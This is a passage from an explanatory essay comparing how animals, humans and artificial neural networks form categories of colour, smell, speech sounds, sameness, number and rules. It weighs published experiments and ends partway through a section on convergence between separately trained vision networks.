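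Altschul and colleagues conclude that people use words such as *bird* and *flower* to help them sort photographs, and rely on a method they share with monkeys when they have no words to use. The results fit this explanation but don't establish that the method is shared. The monkeys had far more practice, and two species can both be right 70% of the time even if each confuses different painters.

Altschul and colleagues also argue that associations between features and rewards can't explain what the monkeys did, partly because the monkeys did better than a program that tallied small visual features regardless of their position in the picture. However, the common elements model learns associations from the features that a layered network extracts, which can be much richer. When the researchers sorted the paintings using the third layer of AlexNet, they completed 33% of the sequences, and using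 later layers raised this only to 35%. Features of middling complexity may therefore be enough for the paintings, and a simple learning rule could link those features to rewards.

### How brains group objects

Brain recordings can show how an animal groups objects even when it gets no reward for sorting them. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008), studied the *inferior temporal cortex*, the late stage of the primate visual pathway, whose neurons respond to objects. They showed the same 92 pictures to people in a brain scanner and to two macaques with electrodes in their brains. They then compared the species by representational similarity across all 4,186 pairs of pictures.

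In both species, the patterns of brain activity for animals and people formed one cluster and those for inanimate objects another. Within the first cluster, faces were separate from bodies. The similarities between patterns in one species had a correlation of about 0.5 with those in the other, even though one set was measured from blood flow and the other from the firing of single neurons. The two species also partly matched in which items within a category had the most similar patterns.

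This is better evidence of a shared way of organising objects than any sorting score, because neither species had to put the pictures into these categories. It doesn't explain why they share it, since macaques and people are close relatives with similar eyes, bodies and social lives, and may have inherited the same arrangement. All three views would predict this agreement.

Pigeons are a better test because their brains are so different from those of primates. Azizi and colleagues (2019) recorded from single neurons in two areas of the pigeon's forebrain, one at a later stage of visual processing than the other, while the birds looked at photographs of objects. A linear rule could separate pictures of animate and inanimate things using the neurons' activity in the later area, but not in the earlier one. The birds' task didn't depend on this distinction. In pigeons, as in primates, the distinction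 becomes easier to read from neural activity at a later stage of processing.

This result is weaker than the clusters found in macaques, which show that the distinction plays a large part in how the brain arranges objects, because a linear rule can find a distinction even if it plays only a small part. A simple model that pooled the outputs of edge detectors could also separate the animate pictures from the rest, so the outlines alone contain part of the distinction. But the model relied on different features from the neurons, which Azizi and colleagues take as a sign that the pigeon's brain does something more abstract. Pusch and colleagues consider the pigeon's coding of objects intermediate in complexity compared with that of primates, which would fit the birds' greater difficulty with changes of size and viewpoint.

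### Categories that nobody taught

Nearly all the behavioural experiments are open to the objection that people chose the categories, took or selected the pictures, and fed the animals for agreeing with them. Delius and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, Herrnstein and colleagues showed only that pigeons can learn which pictures are worth pecking. Delius and colleagues also found that pigeons and chickens can roughly transfer what they learn between pictures and real objects, but generally fail when the task requires finer distinctions.

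The obvious test would be to let an animal sort a pile of pictures as it likes, but Altschul and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had found a way to study this without rewards or training, except by using language to tell the subject what to do. The closest substitutes are experiments that train an animal to do something else. For example, no one rewarded the rhesus monkeys in the 1982 experiment for grouping fruit with fruit, but their mistakes still followed that grouping. Similarly, animate pictures formed a distinct group in the brain recordings without any training to separate them.

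These results answer much of the objection for broad divisions, such as animals against objects or faces against everything else. They answer less of it for narrower categories like *chair*, where the evidence comes mostly from training. The results also depend on which pictures the experimenters chose. A set with many clear examples of animals and objects, and few things in between, will tend to produce two clusters in any system that responds to the difference.

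The random groups have a similar limitation. They show that *cat* suits a pigeon better than an arbitrary mixture does, but an arbitrary mixture is the weakest possible comparison. A pigeon might learn *things to perch on* faster than *chair*, and group the back of a chair with a branch more readily than it groups the chair with a beanbag. An experimenter could test this by training some pigeons on the human category and others on the one that suits a bird's body, using the same pictures and making sure the members of each group look equally alike. If the birds learned the human category at least as fast, that would be evidence against the observer-relative view, at least for that category. If they learned *things to perch on* much faster, their success with chairs would look more like a result of the training.

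## Whether shared senses produce shared categories

Photographs of chairs and cats differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference an animal uses to tell them apart. Colour is easier to study. Hue changes gradually, with no gap between green and blue to mark a boundary, and biologists know a good deal about the eye cells that detect it, called *cones*. Macaques have three types of cone, almost the same as those in people. Dogs have two types and birds have four. If similar cones were enough to produce the same categories, macaques would divide up colours as people do. Dogs and birds would divide them differently if shared categories required similar cones.

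### Colour in macaques

Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested four macaques on 64 colours of equal brightness and saturation. The colours were evenly spaced around the hue circle of CIELUV, an international standard colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc for three-quarters of a second, then a blank grey screen, then four discs, one of them identical to the first. It got a drink only for looking at the exact match. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials in total.

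The researchers looked for colour categories in the monkeys' memory errors. They didn't ask the monkeys to sort colours, so the monkeys couldn't learn human categories from the task. A monkey with a category centred on orange should misremember both reddish and yellowish oranges as closer to that centre than they were. When English speakers do a similar task, their errors lean towards four centres, roughly pink, orange, green and blue.

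A standard analysis, which averages the direction of the errors for each colour, suggested that the monkeys shared two categories, one centred on peach and one on teal. But unevenness in the colour scale, CIELUV, would produce the same result. If CIELUV packs colours too tightly around teal, a monkey that has just seen a colour at the edge of that region will have more near matches on the teal side, so it will mistakenly pick those more often.

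The two explanations predict different patterns of mistakes. If the category is real, the monkey should mistake a colour for its neighbour nearer the category's centre more often than the reverse. If the scale is uneven, the two colours are simply hard to tell apart, and the monkey should make both mistakes equally often. Garside and colleagues built a model of each explanation, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and compared both with a simpler model that had neither categories nor an uneven scale. The table gives each model's improvement over the simpler one on the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

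| Data | Categories | Uneven scale |
|---|---|---|
| All four macaques | 1,392 | 2,605 |
| One macaque with a possible third category | 829 | 1,939 |
| People | 1,699 | 978 |

The uneven scale explained the macaques' errors better than categories did, including in all 100 repeats of the analysis on resampled trials. For people, categories explained more, though Garside and colleagues think both effects are present.

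One monkey's errors also leaned towards pea green, and its confusions around that colour ran mostly in one direction. Garside and colleagues call this a private category, and take it as proof that their method can detect categories and that monkeys can form them without language. The evidence for this category is weaker than the evidence for the main result. It comes from a single animal with a small injury to its visual cortex, although the researchers kept the discs in the unaffected half of its visual field. The uneven scale also explained that animal's errors as a whole better than categories did.

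Garside and colleagues conclude that similar eyes don't give a species shared colour categories, and suggest that people get theirs through language. The first claim is better supported than the second, since people differ from macaques in many ways besides language. The comparison is also imperfect because the human data in the finer analysis came mainly from people who chose from a continuous ring of colours and got no feedback. People who did the four-choice version online showed a similar pattern, but each did too few trials for the same analysis.

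A later conference abstract, *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, describes two monkeys with long experience of a set of coloured objects that mattered to them. On a similar matching task, each showed four to six biases, compared with two in monkeys without that experience. The exact positions of the biases differed between the two experienced monkeys. The same kind of analysis produced the false peach and teal categories, so a couple of these biases may be false too. The rest suggest that a monkey can acquire colour categories without language, by using colours, as the shared-pressure view would predict.

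### Boundaries in birds and infants

Some experiments with other animals seem to show fixed boundaries. Wright and Cumming (1971), in *Color-naming functions for the pigeon*, trained six pigeons to match coloured lights, then showed them intermediate wavelengths and recorded where they switched answers. The birds switched at much the same wavelengths when the experimenters repeated the test with different training colours. If they had been choosing the nearer training colour, the switching points would have moved.

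People do worse on a test of this kind. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) gave people a blue sword and a green one and had them slice approaching cubes with whichever better matched the stripe on the cube. In some rounds, the researchers shifted the range of stripes towards blue or green, and the hue at which people changed swords moved about half as far. The boundary between pink and purple moved in the same way, as did the switching point when every stripe was a shade of green, where English has no boundary.

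These results suggest that switching points are poor evidence of categories, because a learner that has to choose between two answers must switch somewhere. If switching points were good evidence, the results would mean that pigeons have firmer colour categories than people.

A stricter test is for *categorical perception*, in which two colours on opposite sides of a boundary are easier to tell apart than two equally different colours on the same side. *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird* (Caves, Green and colleagues, 2018) reports it in female zebra finches, which prefer males with red beaks to males with orange ones. The researchers chose eight colours from red to orange, spaced about equally to a zebra finch's eye. They taught 26 birds to find seeds under two-coloured discs and ignore plain ones, which a bird can do reliably only if it sees that the two halves differ.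 For colours two steps apart, the birds' success rate was 26 percentage points higher when the pair straddled the line between the fifth and sixth colours than when both colours were on the same side of it.

The same group then tested ten Bengalese finches, which belong to the same family but are only black, brown and white. Caves, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, report no sign of the boundary. Differences in brightness largely explained which colours these birds could tell apart. The small sample is unlikely to explain the missing boundary. When the researchers drew ten zebra finches at random from the original 26, the fifth-to-sixth step still stood out in 994 of 1,000 draws.

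Zebra finches and Bengalese finches probably have almost identical cones, although nobody had measured those of the Bengalese finch. If so, they categorise colour differently despite having similar eyes, and the difference matches how each species uses colour. But two species are too few to establish the pattern, and zebra finches also have a blue-green boundary that plays no known part in their signals.

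In *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories* (2010), Davidoff and Fagot measured the smallest differences that two baboons and two women could detect between blues and greens. The baboons could detect slightly smaller differences, and both species found the same hues harder to tell apart, with correlations between individuals of 0.81 to 0.89. Neither species was especially sensitive at the boundary between blue and green. In a second experiment, people remembered blues and purples better when the choices fell on opposite sides of the boundary between the two colours, but baboons didn't. Davidoff and Fagot also reject a 1979 report of human-like colour categories in macaques, because its pairs from different categories were an average of 18.7 steps apart on a standard colour scale, while its pairs from the same category were only 5.2 steps apart.

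The behaviour of human infants is harder to explain without inborn categories. At four months, babies who have grown used to one colour react more to a colour from a new category than to a new colour from the same category. The original 1976 study spaced its colours by wavelength, which is a poor guide to how different they look, but later studies with better spacing found much the same thing. Garside and colleagues object that babies of this age have already had months of exposure to their culture. The babies can't have learned colour words, though, so their culture would have to influence them through things like toys and clothes, as it may have for the experienced monkeys. Davidoff and Fagot argue that if the categories are in place at four months, it is odd that children take another year and a half to learn their first colour word.

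### The same fruit to different eyes

For *In the eye of the beholder* (2021), Valenta, Bornbusch and colleagues asked 786 people to pick one of ten colour words for each of 67 wild fruits from Madagascar and Uganda. They also measured the light each fruit reflects and used it to calculate how strongly the fruit would stimulate the two types of cone in a dog and the four in a typical bird.

In the bird model, the fruits that people called red, green and yellow formed fairly distinct groups, while those they called orange, pink and white did not. The dog model separated fewer of the human categories, and fruits that people called red overlapped with those they called green. A dog might still recognise a ripe fruit by its smell, but redness isn't part of the world it perceives (its *Umwelt*).

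The study supports a limited version of the observer-relative view. Losing a type of cone removes some distinctions, and experience with fruit can't restore them by sight. An extra type reduces agreement less, at least for the most common colours. But the bird model probably overstates the agreement, because it leaves out ultraviolet light, which many birds can see and people can't. The models also cover only the eye. They show which fruits would look similar to an animal, and the macaque results are a reason not to infer its categories from that similarity.

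### What colour words add

Languages divide colours differently. Davidoff and Fagot report that Berinmo, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and Himba, spoken in Namibia, each have five basic colour terms and don't separate blue from green. In memory tests, speakers of these languages did better with pairs of colours that crossed a boundary in their own language, but not with pairs that crossed the English boundary between blue and green. People also seem to use words while they compare colours. In another experiment, the advantage for pairs that crossed a boundary disappeared when people did a distracting verbal task, but not when they did a visual one.

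Yet the languages are far from arbitrary. Many with about five terms have one for reds, one for yellows and one that covers both green and blue. In *Efficient compression in human color naming and its evolution* (2018), Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues explain such regularities by treating a colour vocabulary as a code. A speaker has a colour in mind, *M*, and says a word, *W*, from which a listener tries to reconstruct the colour, *U*. An efficient vocabulary makes

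*I*(*M*; *W*) − β *I*(*W*; *U*)

as small as possible. The first term is the number of bits about the colour that the speaker must encode in the word, and the second is the number that the word gives the listener about the colour. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth. With eight equally common hues, two words that cover four hues each require one bit, and a separate word for every hue requires three. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared English and 110 languages from non-industrial societies with the theoretical optimum, and all came close to it. On this account, languages differ mainly in where they strike the balance between simplicity and accuracy.

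Compression alone can't explain where the boundaries fall. Suppose the eight hues are evenly spaced around a circle. There are four equally good ways to divide them into two runs of four neighbours, so two languages would share the same division only by luck or by contact. Now suppose the hues are bunched at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees and at 180, 190, 200 and 210 degrees. One division keeps hues with the same name within 30 degrees of each other, while the other three each give a single name to hues 170 degrees apart.

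This suggests how the uneven scale that Garside and colleagues found, though not itself a set of categories, could lead people to similar ones. It makes some categories more efficient than others, so people with the same eyes would have reason to divide colours similarly once they needed to talk about them. The division between warm and cool colours may have begun this way. Discover's *Even Monkeys Can Tell Red from Grue* reports that the boundary between them in the world's languages tracks how strongly a colour stimulates one type of cone relative to another, and that warm and cool colours activate different clusters of neurons in macaques.

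People would still need language to settle on a number of words and a common way of using them. Agreeing on usage matters even when everyone has the same eyes. Davidoff and Fagot cite a simulation in which robots with human colour vision developed different categories unless they communicated, a result close to the macaque findings. The need to communicate is also a pressure in Kulveit's sense, and it acts on groups more than on individuals.

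### Smell

Smell is a better test of whether species with different sense organs can share categories. Insects detect odours with receptors that evolved separately from those of mammals, so any similarity between a mosquito's sense of smell and a person's is unlikely to come from a shared organ.

In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Brian Lee and colleagues trained a network on the structures of about 5,000 molecules and the words people had used to describe their smells. The network learned to place molecules with similar descriptions close together on an internal map. The researchers had 15 trained volunteers rate several hundred molecules outside the network's training data. For 53% of these molecules, the network's description was closer to the group's average than the typical volunteer's was.

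Wesley Qian and colleagues (2023) tested the map on other species in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*. They used a molecule's position on the map to predict how receptors, neurons and whole animals responded to it in published experiments. The map worked for nearly all the land animals they considered, including insects, even though its labels came only from people.

Their explanation is that the map reflects the chemistry of living things. Molecules close together on it often occur in the same substances, and organisms can often turn one into another in a few chemical steps, even when their shapes are quite different. A ripening fruit gives off a family of such molecules, and an animal looking for fruit benefits from treating them as alike, whatever receptors it has. This is better evidence for the world-given view than anything in the research on colour, because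 the agreement holds across very different sense organs and a specific feature of the world can explain it.

Qian and colleagues' result does not yet show that a mosquito and a person have the same categories. They fitted new prediction rules to the data from other species, so their result is a form of predictivity. Like the two minds that sorted fruit and toys, a mosquito and a person could hold the same information but weight it so differently that they group smells differently.

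Later work also makes it less clear how much the human descriptions contributed. In *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024), Farzaneh Taleb and colleagues showed that a network trained only on chemical structures produced representations that predicted people's odour ratings and similarity judgments. Some of the agreement between species may therefore come from regularities in chemistry that many different learners would pick up.

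### Sound

English speakers tell *d* from *t* largely by the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of the voice. The delay can take any value, but people hear *d* up to a certain point and *t* beyond it. Many researchers once took this as a sign that humans have a special capacity for speech.

Patricia Kuhl and James Miller tested the idea on chinchillas, rodents whose hearing is similar to ours, in *Speech perception by the chinchilla* (1975). They trained the animals to respond differently to syllables beginning with *d* and *t*, including artificial ones in which the voice started 0 or 80 milliseconds after the consonant's release. They then played syllables with delays in between. The chinchillas switched from the *d* response to the *t* response at about 34 milliseconds, and English speakers switched at about 35.

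The virtual-reality experiment suggests an objection. An animal that simply split the range of delays in half would have switched at 40 milliseconds, fairly close to the human boundary. Kuhl and Miller's 1978 follow-up largely answers this. Over the same range, both species switched at around 25 milliseconds for *b* and *p* and around 42 for *g* and *k*. Splitting the range in half would have put all three boundaries in the same place. More likely, the mammalian ear is more sensitive to some differences in timing than others, and English boundaries fall where the differences are easy to hear.

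Davidoff and Fagot advise caution about the wider research. Artificial syllables differ in loudness and pitch as well as timing, so two listeners can agree on a boundary while using different cues. Not every experiment has found categorical perception in animals, and monkeys and people put the boundary between *r* and *l* in different places. Some languages also don't use the boundary that the chinchillas found. Spanish speakers divide Spanish *d* from Spanish *t* at a much shorter delay, so the English boundary is closer to the chinchillas' than to the Spanish one.

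## Whether animals and machines share concepts of sameness, number and rule

Colours, smells and consonants have physical properties that a sense organ can detect. A pair of identical photographs and a pair of identical musical notes share no such property, yet people recognise that the items in each pair are the *same*. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, call sameness a relational concept because it applies only to two or more things together. The common elements model, which works by strengthening the features that a category's members share, would struggle to learn it. If distantly related species and artificial networks nevertheless have such concepts, convergence extends beyond perception.

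### Same and different

A pigeon that matches red with red and green with green may have learned only two separate facts about colours. A harder test is to train the birds on shapes and then give them colours to match. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* treats success on this test as fairly convincing evidence of a concept of sameness. But pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway, as *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* points out, so their success may owe little to the training on shapes.

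In 1988, Anthony Wright and colleagues got a clearer result by using many more pictures. Pusch and colleagues report that pigeons that worked on 152 pairs a day, from a set of 232 pictures, applied what they had learned to pictures they had never seen, while pigeons trained on a much smaller set did not. A bird could memorise the nine ordered pairs that three pictures make, but 232 pictures make 53,824, so comparing the two pictures is much easier than remembering the answers. This fits the shared-pressure view, because birds of the same species learned the relation under one kind of training and not under another.

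Crows learn such rules much faster than pigeons. Chickadees can learn the rule for sounds, as Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012) found in *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees*. The birds applied the rule to new notes within the pitch range used in training, but only to a limited extent outside it. Their concept was therefore still partly tied to the sounds they had learned it from.

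Even insects pass some of these tests. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes how Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed bees a coloured disc at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze. One arm had the same colour and the other a different one, and only the matching arm held sugar solution. When the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white gratings, the bees chose the matching grating. Other bees transferred the rule from smells to colours.

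Ducklings learn a relation without reward. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes how Martinho and Kacelnik exposed ducklings for about half an hour to a moving object with two parts, which were either the same or different in shape or colour. The ducklings then preferred a new object whose parts were related in the same way. They received no food for matching a human category, so the experiment avoids the main objection to the work on picture sorting.

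But all these animals might have been responding to how much variety they saw or smelled. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* raises this problem for match-to-sample tasks in general. One measure of variety is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the display that consists of icon *i*. It gives these values:

| Display | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 copies of one icon | 0 bits |
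| 15 copies of one icon and 1 other | 0.34 bits |
| 2 different icons | 1 bit |
| 16 different icons | 4 bits |

Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons to make one response when all the icons in a grid matched and another when all of them differed. The birds readily transferred this to new icons, according to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*. If a bird trained on grids of 16 icons drew its boundary halfway between the two kinds, at 2 bits of entropy (a measure of variety), it would treat a pair of different icons, which has only 1 bit, as "same". Michael Young and Wasserman found that pigeons tended to make this mistake when the displays contained only a few icons. Most people call a display different if it contains any difference.

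The ducklings may also have been sensitive to variety. Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, studied how ducklings learn the variety of colours in an object and transfer this to new objects. For the bees, *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* offers a mechanism that doesn't require comparison. In this model, neurons respond more weakly to a stimulus they have just responded to. A bee could link a weak response with sugar and so pick the matching arm, whatever the colour, pattern or smell.

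Variety is a relation, since no single icon is varied, so these animals still seem to have learned something more abstract than a feature. But it may not be the human concept of sameness. A pigeon and a person could agree about every pair of photographs in Wright's experiment, where the entropy is always 0 or 1, and still disagree once the number of pictures changed.

### Number

Three crows and three coins may have nothing in common except their number. The neurobiologist Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded from single neurons in monkeys and crows that had to match displays by their number of dots. Many neurons fired most for a particular number. One tuned to four would fire less for three or five dots, and less still for one or eight.

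Neurons that prefer a particular number are more broadly tuned when that number is larger. Their tuning follows ratios more than differences, so 4 and 8 are about as distinct as 8 and 16. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) reports this pattern in the medial temporal lobe of people, the frontal and parietal cortex of monkeys, and the nidopallium caudolaterale of crows. Biologists often compare this crow forebrain region with the primate prefrontal cortex, but *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity in the crow endbrain* notes that the forebrains of birds and primates have very different architectures. Close kinship therefore can't explain why crows share the pattern with primates, though it might explain why monkeys and people share it.

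On the world-given view, this is because the world consists of separate objects, and any capable mind will find it useful to represent how many there are. Work on artificial networks at first seemed to support this view. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, found units tuned to number in a network trained only to recognise objects. The network seemed to have picked up number from photographs.

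But learning may not have been necessary. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which scrambled what it had learned. When they showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, they found that it still had units tuned to particular numbers.

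The group traced this tuning to combinations of simpler units, some of which respond more as the number of dots rises and others less. The following made-up responses show how adding two such units can produce a preference for three:

| Dots | Rising unit | Falling unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A network with thousands of random connections will contain some combinations like this by chance. KAIST, the South Korean university where the group works, concludes that innate abilities can arise without learning from the statistical complexity of layered circuits.

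This refutes the claim that a network has to learn number tuning from the world. It also weakens the argument from crows and monkeys. If any layered visual system can easily produce such tuning, two species could have similar neurons without either having discovered anything about its surroundings. The world may still have contributed indirectly, because AlexNet's design follows that of animal visual systems, which evolved among separate objects. AlexNet also applies the same filter at every position, so even before training it treats a dot on the left like a dot on the right.

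Training also affects how a network represents number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition* (2021) compared trained and untrained versions of a network. In the untrained version, the units' preferred numbers were bunched towards the extremes, with a third of the tuned units preferring an empty display. The units' average responses were also more variable. Real neurons cover the middle of the range more evenly. Random connections can therefore produce a rough sense of number, but animals' sense of number may require experience, evolution or both.

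Researchers also disagree about whether a mind needs number-tuned units. Stoianov and Zorzi built a network that learned to reconstruct 51,200 images of up to 32 objects. The activity of some of its units rose or fell steadily as the number of objects increased. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes this kind of code, called a summation code, as the more general mechanism. Two systems could then judge number equally well but represent it differently.

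### Categories with and without a simple rule

A learner may also group things by a rule that it can apply to new cases. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, review experiments that separate rules from other ways of learning. The experiments use discs with stripes that vary in width and tilt. Suppose width and tilt each run from 0 to 100. In one task, a disc belongs to category A if its stripes are narrower than 50, whatever their tilt. In the other, a disc might belong to A if its stripes' tilt is greater than their width, so the learner has to combine the two. For example, a disc with stripes of width 40 is in A if their tilt is 60 but not if it is 20.

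The second task is the first one rotated by 45 degrees. The categories are equally compact and equally far apart in both tasks, so a learner that takes in each disc as a whole should find them equally hard, whereas a learner that can attend to width alone should find the first task easier.

People learned the first task faster and better than the other, and so did rhesus macaques. In the first 600 trials of whichever task they did second, the macaques scored 90% if it was the first task described here and 67% if it was the other. Capuchin monkeys gave similar results, but pigeons learned both tasks at the same speed and to the same level. Monkeys can't state a rule in words, so the advantage doesn't require language.

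Smith and colleagues suggest that pigeons may show how vertebrates learned categories before some of them evolved a system for rules. This may underestimate pigeons, since some can evidently concentrate on one feature, even if doing so doesn't help them with striped discs. In *Focused and distributed*, a 2026 experiment on pigeons' attention, one of the six birds relied entirely on the single feature that always gave the right answer, and another almost entirely. The other four spread their attention more widely.

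Monkeys' rules also seem less flexible than people's. When Zakrzewski and colleagues tested new discs in an untrained part of the range, both species applied the one-dimensional rule immediately, but they were still getting feedback after every choice. When feedback came only at the end of a block, people still transferred the rule, but preliminary results suggested that monkeys did so much less well. *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* (2025) reports a related failure in 22 baboons. When cued, they had to match a sample on a different dimension from the one they preferred, and they showed no sign of extending this rule to new cases.

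Species agree more about which categories are hard. Smith and colleagues describe a task in which only the combination of colours predicts the category, much like the "match" feature in the discussion of the ugly duckling theorem. After thousands of trials, macaques were only 75% correct. In other tasks, macaques, pigeons and people all began by assuming that an item belongs with the group it most resembles, and so misplaced the exceptions. One macaque was still getting them wrong after 60,000 trials.

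Smith and colleagues think natural selection produced this shared assumption because eagles look broadly like other eagles, as snakes do other snakes and leopards other leopards, while berries almost never divide into kinds by an arbitrary combination of colours. This would support the world-given view. But part of their evidence that nature is like this is the animals' difficulty with such tasks, which is also what they want to explain. Their other evidence, from research on the structure of natural kinds, is more useful because it doesn't depend on these experiments.

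### Apes and the animal kingdom

Some groups of animals are too varied to share an obvious look. Vonk (2013), in *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, showed four orangutans and a gorilla a photograph of an animal, then two more, and rewarded them for touching the one from the same group as the first. At first the groups were primate species or families, such as lemurs. Later they were birds, reptiles, insects, mammals and fish, and Vonk chose pictures within each group that looked as different as possible. The correct match for a stingray might be the head of a blenny.

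All five apes soon did better than chance. The orangutans matched at both levels spontaneously, while the gorilla had to learn the broader groups. Scientific American's *Many Animals Can Think Abstractly* presents this as a sign that the apes had concepts based on more than shared physical traits. But Vonk expected the apes to use visible features, because they had only photographs to go on, and she suspects that different species solve such tasks in different ways. Fish often share visible features such as fins even when their outlines differ, so an ape could match one fish to another without any idea of what makes something a fish. Vonk's conclusion that apes can form these groups without knowing biology is well supported, but the groups may be categories rather than concepts.

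### Pairings that work in both directions

A person who learns that an animal is called a dog can think of the word when they see the animal, and of the animal when they hear the word. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference, a potential singularity of the human brain*, tested whether monkeys also link what they learn in both directions. They exposed 31 people and two macaques to four pairs of a picture and a made-up spoken word. The picture always came first in two of the pairs, and the word always came first in the other two.

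The researchers then scanned the participants' brains while presenting some wrong pairs. A stronger response to a wrong pair than to a right one is a sign of surprise, which means the brain has learned the pairing. On a few trials they also reversed the order, presenting the word before the toy. A person who has learned that a toy car goes with the word *babu* should be surprised to hear *babu* and then see a toy duck, even though the car had always come first.

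People's brains showed surprise in both orders, across a wide network that extended beyond language areas. The monkeys needed two more weeks of exposure, and then showed surprise only in the order they had learned. Spoken words may not suit monkeys, so a second experiment paired pictures with abstract shapes and gave the monkeys larger rewards for some of them. Three monkeys learned these pairs after only 24 presentations each, but still didn't reverse them. People reversed them, and later rated the reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the originals.

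The monkeys learned the second set so quickly that slow learning is unlikely to explain their failure. But only four monkeys took part in the two experiments, and van Kerkoerle and colleagues mention reports of spontaneous reversal in a sea lion, a beluga whale and possibly one baboon out of 20. They suggest that some of these animals may have learned to reverse pairs through extensive training in both directions. People get a lot of this training from language, which could explain the difference between adults and monkeys. Language is less likely to explain why infants of four to five months, who can't yet speak, also showed surprise in both directions in an earlier experiment.

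### The argument for a human break

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli make the general case for a break between human and animal minds. They accept that animals detect relations they can perceive, such as how alike two things look, so species may converge on these relations. But they argue that only people have concepts of the roles things play in a relation and can reason about them regardless of appearance. Asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", older children answer "cub". A cub looks nothing like a duckling, but it is a tiger's young, as a duckling is a duck's.

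Penn and colleagues can explain most successes on sameness tests by sensitivity to how varied the items in a display are. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that crows trained to match identical items spontaneously matched relations. After seeing a pair of identical shapes, the crows chose another pair whose shapes matched each other. The result is impressive, but a crow could make the same choice by picking the display that was as varied as the first.

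Variety can't explain how the chimpanzee Sarah solved analogies about what objects are for, such as a key opening a lock and a tin-opener opening a tin. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (2015) accepts that observations like this suggest relational learning, but agrees with Penn and colleagues that they need replication. Because Sarah was a single chimpanzee with years of unusual training, her success can show that the capacity is possible, but not that other chimpanzees have it.

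Another reply comes from work on nested sequences, which resemble a clause inside a clause. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022) describes two crows that learned to peck four brackets in nested order, such as { ( ) }, where random pecking would succeed about 4% of the time. Given new combinations of brackets, the crows nested them much more often than chance, even though any order earned a reward. Remembering which brackets had come early and late in training might have helped, so the result doesn't prove that the crows grasped the structure.

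The monkeys' partial success with rules also makes a sharp divide between humans and other animals less likely. Monkeys can pick out one dimension without words, but they seem to have trouble using the rule without constant feedback. They probably do have rules but apply them less widely than people do. The evidence for a divide is stronger for reversible pairings and analogies about roles, but it doesn't yet show how much of the difference comes from human brains and how much from human training.

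### Relations in vision models

Artificial networks once seemed to have a similar limit. When Stabinger and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021, networks often struggled to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same, although image classifiers were already better than people at some perceptual categories. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best network left the right answer out of its top five guesses about 1.2% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the one person whose results had been published.

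CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images, had already gone beyond perceptual categories in another way. It contained units that responded to spiders, spider webs, Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These don't look alike, so the units grouped them by something closer to a concept. But associating a word with a picture doesn't require a network to compare two objects.

Stabinger and colleagues expected that *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network combine information from distant parts of its input depending on what those parts contain, would help with relations. Later work supported them. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues further trained several networks on pairs of objects. Some transformers, which are networks built around attention, then judged sameness almost perfectly on kinds of images absent from this training. They transferred best after training on plain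 shapes without colour or texture, so the choice of examples mattered for the networks, as it had for Wright's pigeons.

These tests used pairs, so accuracy alone can't show whether a network compares the objects or measures the variety in the image. In 2024, Michael Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues looked inside vision transformers and found signs that earlier layers represent each object and later layers compare them. This is more direct evidence for a relation than any of the transfer tests on animals provides. It would be useful to test multimodal models, which take in both images and text, on the displays that pigeons and people responded to differently. A model that treated 16 different icons as different but two different icons as the same would be measuring variety.

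## Whether separately trained machines converge

Artificial networks are easier to compare than animals, because researchers can record every unit and show the networks as many items as they like. Huh and colleagues tested their prediction that capable networks will come to share one statistical model of reality. They counted how many of 19 varied classification tasks each of 78 image-processing networks could solve. They then measured the networks' nearest-neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places, using ten neighbours for each photograph. The networks that solved the most tasks overlapped most with one another.

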